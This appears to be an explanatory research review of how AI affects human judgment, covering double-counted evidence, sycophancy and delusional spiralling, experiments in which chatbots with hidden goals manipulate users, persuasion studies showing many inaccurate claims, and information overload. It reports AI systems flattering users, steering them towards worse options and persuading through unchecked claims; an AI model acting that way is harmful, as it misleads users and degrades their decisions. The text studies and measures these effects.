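The mistake can be far larger when the question is about something rare. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83.1 per cent. So if the AI just repeats the conclusion it read in the doctor's notes, she could become 83 per cent sure that the patient has the disease when the chance is still only 6.5 per cent.

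Most real cases lie between full independence and copying. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat knowledge as a collection of separate cues. The *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In their model, she adds up her own evidence and the AI's, with weights that depend on how well she recognises the overlap and how much she trusts the AI.

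When a person and the AI are equally well informed, the ideal weight on each is 1/(1 + λ), or two thirds if half the cues overlap. If she ignores the overlap, she gives each a weight of 1. Both weightings lead to the same answer, so she makes the same decisions as an ideal user but is too confident in them.

When one side knows more than the other, double counting can also change decisions. Suppose an editor has four equally useful cues about each claim and is right 80 per cent of the time using them. The AI has only two of those cues, so she should ignore it. If she adds its evidence to hers, she counts two cues twice and gives the other two too little weight. Under the model's assumptions, her accuracy falls only to about 79 per cent, but her confidence on a claim with typical evidence rises from about 80 to 89 per cent.

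Amin and colleagues, who belong to the same MIT group, worked out when this makes assistance harmful for someone estimating a quantity. Let S be the precision of what she already knows (one divided by the variance), and a the precision of the AI's information. Her expected squared error is 1/S without the AI. With it, if she ignores the overlap, the error is

1/(S + a) + 2λa/(S + a)²

which is smaller than 1/S only when a is greater than (2λ − 1)S. If less than half of the AI's information is already familiar to her, the AI always helps. If 60 per cent is familiar, an AI with less than a fifth of her precision makes her estimates worse.

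In the yes-or-no version of the model, a more capable AI can also make a person less accurate, because it gives her stronger evidence to count twice. If she ignores the overlap but otherwise trusts the AI fully, this can happen once the overlap exceeds 50 per cent. Distrust protects her somewhat by raising that threshold, to about 86 per cent if she gives the AI only 28.5 per cent of the weight that independent evidence would deserve.

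That figure of 28.5 per cent is Kong and colleagues' estimate of trust from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 points even though people gave it so little weight. In a simulation, adjusting people's trust added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. (Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) presents the 2.6 points as the result of a test, but the researchers calculated them rather than observing them.)

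This low trust seems to conflict with the film experiments, in which people stopped answering "don't know" and followed an AI that was nearly always wrong. They may have done so because most of them knew little about the films. Someone with no evidence of her own will adopt the AI's answer even if she gives it only a little weight.

The ChatBench data can't show how much people neglect correlation, because the overlap was too small for a good estimate. Amin and colleagues cite experiments on how people form beliefs and a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that people neglect it. A more direct test would give the AI either the same documents as the participant or different ones, and tell the participant which. Her confidence should rise less when the AI agrees with her after reading the same documents.

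Agreement can also strengthen an existing mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and Hou (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who worked with AI agents in 24 matches. The players rarely misused AI suggestions overall. But when a suggestion matched a player's own wrong first answer, the rate of underreliance was 64.5 per cent, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias. The AI's stated confidence was little help because it was close to chance when the players and the AI disagreed.

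### What a flatterer's agreement is worth

Sycophancy also makes agreement less informative, because the AI may agree regardless of the evidence. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 80 per cent of the time when he is wrong. If he starts out 50 per cent sure and it agrees, the probability that he is right is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If he takes it for an honest advisor that agrees only 10 per cent of the time when he is wrong, he will be 90 per cent sure instead.

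Disagreement from the same chatbot should change his confidence more than agreement does. The chatbot disagrees 10 per cent of the time when he is right and 20 per cent when he is wrong, so an objection should lower his confidence from 50 to 33 per cent. The borrower's chatbot would have praised either conclusion about her loan, so its praise gave her no information about which was right.

A researcher therefore needs to measure separately how often an AI agrees with users who are right and with users who are wrong. An overall agreement rate of 90 per cent could come from a flattering system, or from an honest one whose users are usually right. She can ask the AI the same factual question several times, changing only the answer the user claims to believe. For questions without a known answer, such as who is to blame for a quarrel, she can present the same facts from each person's side. If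 the AI tells both people that the other is entirely to blame, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

Measuring how flattery affects people requires an experiment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisors did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own. After sycophantic advice, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

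Some of these people may have been in the right, and the researchers couldn't check. But random assignment should have spread them about equally between the groups, so if one group is surer on average, at least one group must be miscalibrated. It could be the group without flattery, if people are normally too ready to blame themselves, although that seems less likely in a quarrel. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, so they could miss someone who is angry after a chat but apologises the next day.

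The ratings suggest that users won't report the problem, and that a developer who trains a model on their approval may make it worse. Sabouri and colleagues found a similar gap without flattery. Their participants most liked advice that offered plausible but tangential context, yet their accuracy improved most with plain evidence or step-by-step explanations. The study tested each style on only five claims, so this is weak evidence about the particular styles.

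### Delusional spiralling

Some people have become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such conversations. In the simulations, sycophancy can cause this overconfidence even in a user who updates his beliefs perfectly rationally. Neither preventing the chatbot from making false claims nor telling users that it might be sycophantic removed the effect.

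A chatbot can create false confidence using only true statements, as an example with invented figures shows. A man thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. Of ten relevant facts, three are twice as likely if there is a plot, and seven are twice as likely if there isn't. Together, they put the odds of a plot at 8 to 128, or about a 6 per cent chance. But if the chatbot mentions only the three facts that support his suspicion, and he takes them for a fair sample, the odds become 8 to 1, and he is 89 per cent sure there is a plot.

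People seem to mistake a selection of information for all of it. Magyar Hírlap's *Az algoritmus csapdája* (2026) describes an experiment by Giwon Bahg, Brandon Turner and colleagues in which 346 people learned to tell apart types of imaginary crystal-like aliens. When an algorithm chose what information they got, they explored only a narrow part of the information available. They often gave wrong answers in the test that followed and were confident in them. The participants had no earlier opinions to flatter, so selection alone can produce false confidence.

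The model of spiralling shows that sycophancy could cause spirals, but it doesn't estimate how many people are affected. Real users also talk to friends, read the news and sleep on things, and any of these may interrupt a spiral. The researcher controls cause and effect in a simulation, but in real life someone who is already becoming ill may seek out a chatbot that agrees with him. A study of real cases would have to separate the effects of the chatbot's sycophancy from those of the existing illness.

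An "ideal Bayesian", meaning a perfectly rational user, is well calibrated on average if his assumptions about the chatbot are correct, so about 99 per cent of the claims he is 99 per cent sure of are true. A spiral must then be either rare bad luck or the result of a wrong assumption. But he can be well calibrated across all the chatbots he might meet and still be badly misled by the one he uses.

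A warning helps more when the user can easily recognise flattery. Suppose he knows that half of all chatbots always agree with him, while the other half judge each new piece of evidence independently and are right 90 per cent of the time. If he starts out 50 per cent sure of his view, he should be 63 per cent sure after one agreement but only 57 per cent sure after ten in a row, because ten agreements suggest that the chatbot always agrees. The warning works here because the flattering chatbots never disagree. A chatbot that objected to small points and agreed on the important one would be harder to catch.

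## How to measure manipulation

A chatbot can flatter a user by confirming what she already thinks, but it can also steer her towards a conclusion that someone else has chosen, such as buying a particular product. Whether this is manipulation depends on how the chatbot does it, because good advisers also change people's minds.

Suppose two chatbots each talk 20 of every 100 tenants into buying home insurance. The first tells them how common burglary is in their area and what a typical claim pays. The second falsely tells them that the offer ends tonight. A study that recorded only who bought insurance would give both chatbots the same score. It would also give a zero to a third chatbot that tried to manipulate every tenant through guilt but sold no policies.

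### What a change of belief leaves out

Conversations with AI can lead people towards the truth or away from it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a later paper by Costello and others in which LLMs convinced people to believe such theories. A researcher has to know that the theories are false to call the first change in belief an improvement, and has to know what the AI wrote to call either change the result of manipulation.

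One way to separate manipulation from persuasion by evidence is to vary both the technique and the merits of the case. In this invented experiment, chatbots recommend either the better or the worse of two savings accounts to people who prefer the other one:

| Technique | Switch when the chatbot recommends the better account | Switch when it recommends the worse account |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, relevant evidence | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
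| False deadline | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Evidence works much better when it supports the better account. The false deadline works equally well for both accounts, as one would expect of influence that gets around people's reasoning. A researcher who tested only recommendations of the better account would see only that the false deadline worked slightly less well than evidence.

The test isn't perfect, because a chatbot could also move many people to the worse account by carefully selecting true facts, and some people may switch because they find the chatbot pleasant. So the researcher still has to read what the chatbots wrote and check whether it was accurate and complete.

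### Counting attempts and effects

Akbulut and colleagues measure manipulation attempts and their effects separately. *Propensity*, their proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. *Efficacy*, their proxy for outcome harm, is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result. They call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because people may have changed their minds in response to ordinary arguments.

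In March 2026 they published tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. There were nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the subject, they said whether they supported a policy such as live facial recognition by the police, how they would divide a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. Each person then entered one of three conditions at random:

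- *Explicit steering*: a chatbot had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- *Non-explicit steering*: a chatbot had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- *Information cards*: there was no chatbot, and participants turned over cards that favoured one side.

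After at least five exchanges with the chatbot, or after reading the cards, participants gave their view again. A *belief flip* meant that someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale. *Belief strengthening* meant that someone neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants then had two chances to act on their views. They could first sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also commit money, by giving up some of their bonus for a campaign group or a trial of the supplement, or by investing an extra $1 in the strategy they had chosen. (The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end.)

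To measure propensity, an AI judge, meaning an LLM that labels text, checked the chatbot's replies for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group of people
- making the user doubt the people and institutions around her
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

### What an odds ratio means

Akbulut and colleagues report effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 30 per cent of people change their minds after talking to a chatbot, and 20 per cent do after reading cards. The odds are 30/70, or 0.43, with the chatbot and 20/80, or 0.25, with the cards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that more people changed their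 minds after reading the cards.

People often misread an odds ratio of 1.71 as "71 per cent more likely". In this example, where the shares are 30 and 20 per cent, people are 50 per cent more likely to change their minds. If the shares were 80 and 70 per cent, the odds ratio would still be 1.71, but people would be only 14 per cent more likely to change their minds, so it is best to report the percentages as well. The percentages in this table come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. Each odds ratio compares a chatbot with the cards.

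| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flip | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Belief strengthening | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
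| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Committing money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The chatbots had the clearest effect in finance, where both kinds of steering produced more belief flips, more strengthening and more investment than the cards did. In public policy, both chatbots changed more views and won more signatures for petitions, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In health, the chatbot with explicit steering flipped more preferences than the cards, but the one with non-explicit steering strengthened fewer (50 per cent against 58, a statistically significant difference). Participants also found the health chatbots more repetitive and less knowledgeable than those in the other two subjects, possibly because of Gemini's built-in safeguards on health.

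### Did more manipulation work better?

The AI judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of the chatbot's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others. These figures cover only the policy conversations, because the team checked the judge's accuracy only on that subject.

Explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, but it did not flip significantly more people's views on policy (49 per cent, compared with 46 per cent under non-explicit steering). People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. But these are correlations. If the chatbot appealed to guilt mainly with people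 who were already resisting, those appeals would seem ineffective even if they persuaded some people.

The finding that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy needs another qualification. Explicit steering significantly increased belief strengthening in finance (49 per cent against 42) and health (59 against 50), and belief flips in health (55 against 41). Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so more manipulation may have worked better there, and the policy results can't rule that out.

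### Weak points of the design

The first problem is that the control group's cards were one-sided too, so the odds ratios measure how much more effective the chatbot was than slanted cards, not the total effect of slanted information. Under explicit steering, the chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 59 per cent of people in health and 49 per cent in finance, but the odds ratios were 1.04 and 4.76. The ratio was much higher in finance because the cards there strengthened the beliefs of only 17 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were more convincing because they took the form of reviews by a focus group. Much of the difference between the odds ratios comes from the cards, so the ratios alone don't show that Gemini was far more influential in finance.

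The chatbots also had the advantage of conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, so an honest chatbot might also have outperformed the cards. To isolate the effect of manipulation, a study would need another chatbot with the same goal that used only sound arguments. The chatbot with non-explicit steering comes closest, but it still produced manipulative cues.

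The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. Akbulut and colleagues combined the experimental conditions for these tests, so the results don't show whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards was larger in one country than in another. They do show that people in the three countries responded differently to the tasks. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. It therefore makes sense not to assume that a result from the UK holds in India.

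Counting cues is also harder than the precise percentages suggest. The AI judge was right on 95 per cent of clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set of difficult cases. When experts reviewed a small sample of these difficult cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below zero. The team treats the experts' closer agreement with the judge as evidence in its favour, but 0.15 is very low and suggests that even experts would struggle to apply these definitions consistently.

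A judge's mistakes distort the measured rate most when manipulation is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge detects 94 per cent of replies with cues but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If 4 per cent of replies really contained a cue, the judge would flag almost 9 per cent of all replies, and more than half of those would be harmless. A low rate such as 8.8 per cent could therefore be far from the true rate, although the large gap between the two kinds of steering is probably real.

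The stakes were also small, since participants could lose at most a bonus of a few dollars. Someone who gives up a dollar on a chatbot's advice may not hand over her savings. Larger stakes would make the results more realistic, but it would be unethical to manipulate people into decisions that could seriously harm them.

Most importantly for research on judgment, no outcome measured whether people decided worse. Neither fund was the wrong choice for everyone, one supplement worked faster while the other had fewer side effects, and people can reasonably disagree about facial recognition. In the investment task, UK and US participants who invested their extra £1 or $1 believed they would double it if their strategy did well, keep it if the strategy stagnated, and lose half of it if the strategy did badly. On those terms, investing would make money on average if the strategy was more than half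 as likely to do well as to do badly. More people invested after talking to a chatbot, and for many of them this may have been the better decision.

### When one option is clearly worse

To measure whether an AI makes decisions worse, researchers need tasks where they know in advance which options are bad. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about money or emotions. Each dilemma had one best option and three harmful ones. In the emotional dilemmas, the harmful options included blaming oneself and withdrawing from the problem. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first agent tried to help them, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a set of manipulation strategies from psychology.

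In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3 per cent with the second agent and 41.5 per cent with the third. In the financial dilemmas, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent in the financial dilemmas, 28.3 and 35.8 per cent, but both are well below 60 per cent.

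These decisions were worse by the researchers' scoring, so the experiment is more informative about judgment than one that only records changed opinions. But it had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap of about 29 points in the emotional dilemmas came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the benefit of good advice. People may also take less care over a hypothetical purchase than a real one.

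The list of strategies made no significant difference to how often people chose badly. This fits the policy results in Akbulut and colleagues' study, where instructions to manipulate added little to the effect of a hidden goal. A developer who searches only for instructions such as "use guilt" could miss the greater danger, that someone has given the model a goal that conflicts with the user's interests.

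Participants were also poor at noticing the manipulation. In the financial dilemmas, 87 per cent found the second agent helpful and 79 per cent the third, compared with 98 per cent for the agent that really was helpful. Only 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the second agent, and 29 per cent in the third, though the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way to detect manipulation.

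### Persuasion by sheer quantity

None of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues covers a chatbot that produces more claims than anyone could check, yet this seems to be how AI persuades best. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with LLMs instructed to persuade them. The experiments tested several strategies from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the other person's moral values. Providing plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the LLMs were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

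More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or about six or seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

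When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the trade-off doesn't mean that lies persuade better than the truth. The inaccuracy may instead be a by-product of making so many claims. The trade-off also isn't inevitable, since training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without reliably changing how persuasive they were. Still, someone who believes a false claim is misinformed whether or not the falsehood was what persuaded her.

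The 2026 experiments tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues, prepare in advance and win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to a conversation unrelated to politics, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not close the gap.

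The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so the result can't establish which of them mattered. But across the different groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did.

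It is debatable whether this is manipulation. The AI gives reasons, as rational persuasion should, and people can learn a lot from a well-informed chatbot. But nobody can scrutinise 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes. In these experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of inaccurate claims (r = 0.05). Researchers studying manipulation should therefore check the accuracy of a model's claims as well as count cues such as guilt and false urgency. They could also send participants a list of corrections afterwards and see how many change their minds back.

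The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is evidence that the AI influenced behaviour, but few people would call a larger donation to a children's charity harmful.

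Most of the effects did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting harm to someone's political opinions, though 1.9 points could matter in a close election. The fading of these effects is less reassuring when people act immediately, because a person who signs a contract during the conversation is still bound by it after she changes her mind.

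### Simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically expose participants to the worst a model might do. Some benchmarks therefore replace the human user with another LLM. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios. The simulated users asked for help with problems such as a purchase, a career choice or loneliness. After four turns, an AI judge scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum of 150 points.

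Four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower even though it is about as capable overall, so manipulation does not simply increase with ability. Yue and colleagues also found that instructing DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy made it less likely to encourage dependence or use emotional blackmail. A developer could run such comparisons overnight, before releasing a model to the public.

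The scores are much weaker evidence of how often these models would manipulate real people. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, which a chatbot would not normally get. The judge was instructed not to give a score of 0 lightly, and to count even one extra sentence of empathy as manipulation if the model had planned it. Human raters agreed with the judge only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46, which means the two sets of scores shared about a fifth of their variation.

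CogManip's measure of harm is even weaker. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and the simulated user's resistance, but this link was partly built in, because they told the simulated user that it had a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted its weaknesses. The same judge also scored both quantities from the same conversation, so a judge that overrated manipulation would probably also underrate resistance.

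Akbulut and colleagues also ran the policy conversations with simulated users, which gives some idea of how far simulations can diverge from reality. The judge found cues in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. The team attributes the difference to how simulated participants behave. The conditions still ranked in the same order, which supports using simulations to compare models or instructions rather than to estimate how common manipulation is.

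### From measurements to thresholds

A developer eventually has to decide whether a model is too manipulative to release. Google included results from this research in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents. But setting a threshold for manipulation is harder than mentioning the risk, and standards for evaluating it are still at an early stage.

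According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems likewise requires significant harm. By that standard, frequent appeals to guilt and fear in a model's replies would not be enough to establish harmful manipulation. But experiments can't ethically cause significant harm, so developers have to infer serious effects from small ones.

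An odds ratio would make a poor threshold. Under a hypothetical limit of 2 for belief strengthening, Gemini with explicit steering would fail in finance, where its odds ratio was 4.76, and pass in health, where it was 1.04, even though it strengthened more people's beliefs in health than in finance. A developer could also pass more easily by writing more persuasive cards for the control group. A limit on the number of additional people who choose a clearly worse option would be easier to interpret, provided the control group received balanced information.

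Estimating the total harm would require combining that number with others. Suppose, using invented figures, that people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot about pensions, and in 1 per cent of them someone has given it a hidden goal. If those conversations lead 5 more people in every 100 to choose a worse pension, and each loses £500, the total loss is £2.5 million. An experiment like that of Sabour and colleagues, with a suitable control group, could estimate the 5 in 100. The share of conversations with a hidden goal depends on who deploys the chatbot and why, so testing the model alone cannot measure it.

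## How to measure information overload

An AI system that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes gives people more than they can check, even if it isn't trying to persuade them. An editor whose colleagues all start drafting with AI has the same problem, and so does a programmer who must approve code that an AI agent writes faster than she can read.

Information counts as overload only if it makes the reader's decisions worse. Volume alone doesn't show this, because a lawyer may have less trouble with 500 well-indexed pages than with three contradictory ones. Feelings don't show it either, because someone can feel overwhelmed and still decide well, or feel fine and miss a lot. *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) found both kinds of definition in management research. Some compared the information a task requires with what a person can process, and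 others relied on feelings such as stress and confusion.

### Twenty documents or sixty

Suppose an editor has an hour to check AI-drafted documents, and one in ten contains an error. With 20 documents, she has three minutes for each and catches 80 per cent of the errors. With 60, she has one minute for each and catches 40 per cent. These figures are invented, and the last column assumes that she doesn't tire.

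| | 20 documents in one hour | 60 documents in one hour | 60 documents in three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Errors caught | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Errors missed | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Documents with a missed error | 2% | 6% | 2% |

The number of documents triples, but the number of missed errors rises ninefold, from 0.4 to 3.6. With enough time, she would still miss 1.2 errors in 60 documents, because there are more errors to miss. Overload causes the other 2.4 misses. A manager who counted only the errors she caught would think she had improved, since that number rises from 1.6 to 2.4.

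She may still be right to skim. If all 60 documents will go out whatever she does, checking 20 properly and leaving 40 unread would let 4.4 errors through, compared with 3.6 if she skims them all. If she can decide how many go out, the answer depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose each document is worth 1 point and each missed error subtracts c points. Checking 20 properly is then worth 20 − 0.4c and skimming 60 is worth 60 − 3.6c, so skimming is better as long as c is below 12.5. The value of c is probably lower than that for a misspelt name in a newsletter, but it is far higher for a wrong dose in a patient leaflet.

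### The inverted U

Many researchers hold that decision quality rises with the amount of information up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U. The idea comes from Schroder, Driver and Streufert (1967). Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023), in *Information overload research in accounting*, describe an earlier experiment behind it, in which groups played a tactical game about invading an island and received different amounts of information. The number of a group's decisions that built on one another was highest at a moderate amount of information.

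However, the number of connected decisions does not measure their quality, because a group could build an elaborate plan on irrelevant reports. Jacoby and colleagues came closer to measuring decision quality in 1974 by studying how shoppers choose between brands, but other researchers disputed the inverted U. Eppler and Mengis called the curve controversial but "finally confirmed".

The results from accounting are less consistent. Hartmann and Weißenberger's review lists 22 results on how the amount of information affects the accuracy of decisions such as predicting bankruptcy. Three found an inverted U, six found only a decline, four found an improvement (three of them only in part), and nine found no significant effect. One of the three inverted Us was partly due to the study's design, because participants couldn't reach the best solution until the researchers gave them more information.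 Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy tends to fall once the load passes a certain level. That is a fair reading, but the evidence for the inverted U is weaker than its fame suggests.

It is hard to test whether accuracy follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as people get more information. If a study compares only two amounts of information, accuracy can rise, fall or stay the same, and each result fits an inverted U if the peak is in the right place. A proper test needs at least three amounts, and preferably a prediction of where the peak will be.

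Iselin's 1996 explanation, also covered in the review, makes the mixed results less surprising. Relevant information reduces uncertainty, but each new item usually reduces it by less than the last, and every item takes effort to process. Decision quality starts to fall when the extra effort does more harm than the new item does good. Irrelevant items do harm from the first one because people have to filter them out. Extra information would not harm someone with unlimited time and attention, since she could ignore whatever didn't help.

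The peak therefore depends on the information, the reader and the time available, and no fixed number of documents is "too many". *Informational stress in cognitive systems*, a review, treats the inverted U as a qualitative guideline. Well-chosen extra information can help a great deal. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026) cites a field experiment in Chile that told university applicants their personal chances of admission. Among students who had previously gone unmatched, this information raised the probability of getting a place by 44 per cent.

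### What to vary

"More information" can mean several things, and an experimenter should change them one at a time:

- *Number of items*: how many documents, alerts or options a person has to consider.
- *Length*: how many words each item takes to convey the same facts.
- *Redundancy*: how much of an item repeats what the others contain. Repeats add nothing to what a person could know, but she has to read them to find that out. They can also mislead her, because people tend to find repeated claims truer, as Allred and colleagues note.
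- *Conflict between sources*: how often items contradict each other or support more than one reading. Samuel, Kashyap and colleagues (2022) treat this kind of ambiguity, which they call equivocality, as a separate property from overload. Two contradictory reports may take longer to sort out than ten that agree.
- *Interruptions*: how often something else demands attention during the task.
- *Time per item*: the minutes available divided by the number of items. Time can matter even when the amount of information stays the same, as in Shaw and Nave's experiment with a 30-second limit.

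*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites research in which people whose attention was under pressure often stopped searching early and gave too little weight to rare events. This could be a serious problem for the editor, because few of the documents she opens have problems.

Layout also affects information overload. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, an experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles, participants who got extra information took longer to make correct decisions but were no more or less accurate. Those with the fullest display were faster and reported less workload than those with a medium one, probably because the fullest display used simple symbols. An AI system that turned ten pages of text into one clear chart could also reduce workload without removing any information.

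### Summaries and their sources

Most AI tools reduce how much people have to read by leaving information out. Whether this helps a reader depends on what she would have learned from the source in the time she had. In a hypothetical example, an AI summary of a 40-page report includes the report's one crucial warning 85% of the time. Readers with two hours for the full report notice the warning 95% of the time, while readers with ten minutes notice it 60% of the time. The summary helps readers who have ten minutes and harms those who have two hours, so an experiment that gives everyone two hours can't show how the summary affects people with less time.

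Some tests of summaries don't involve readers. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles. On average, the source article fully supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in a summary, according to an LLM that checked them. This measures only whether the source supports what the summary includes, so a summary that left out a crucial warning could still score 100 per cent.

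Experiments with readers have had mixed results. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood less from AI summaries than from the original texts, possibly because the summaries omitted important details. But in *ReLay* (2026), 50 people understood more from interactive AI summaries than from longer summaries written by humans. *ReLay* compared two kinds of summary, so it can't show what readers lost by not having the full sources.

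*Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which AI systems passed a news article from one to the next 100 times. People who read the original answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, while those who read the final version answered 42 per cent correctly. The second group also rated their text as less informative, so they partly noticed the loss. Readers of an ordinary summary lose much less information and might not notice. They are also less likely to check the sources, because people who see an AI summary click on fewer of the links below it, according to research cited in *First Impressions* (2026).

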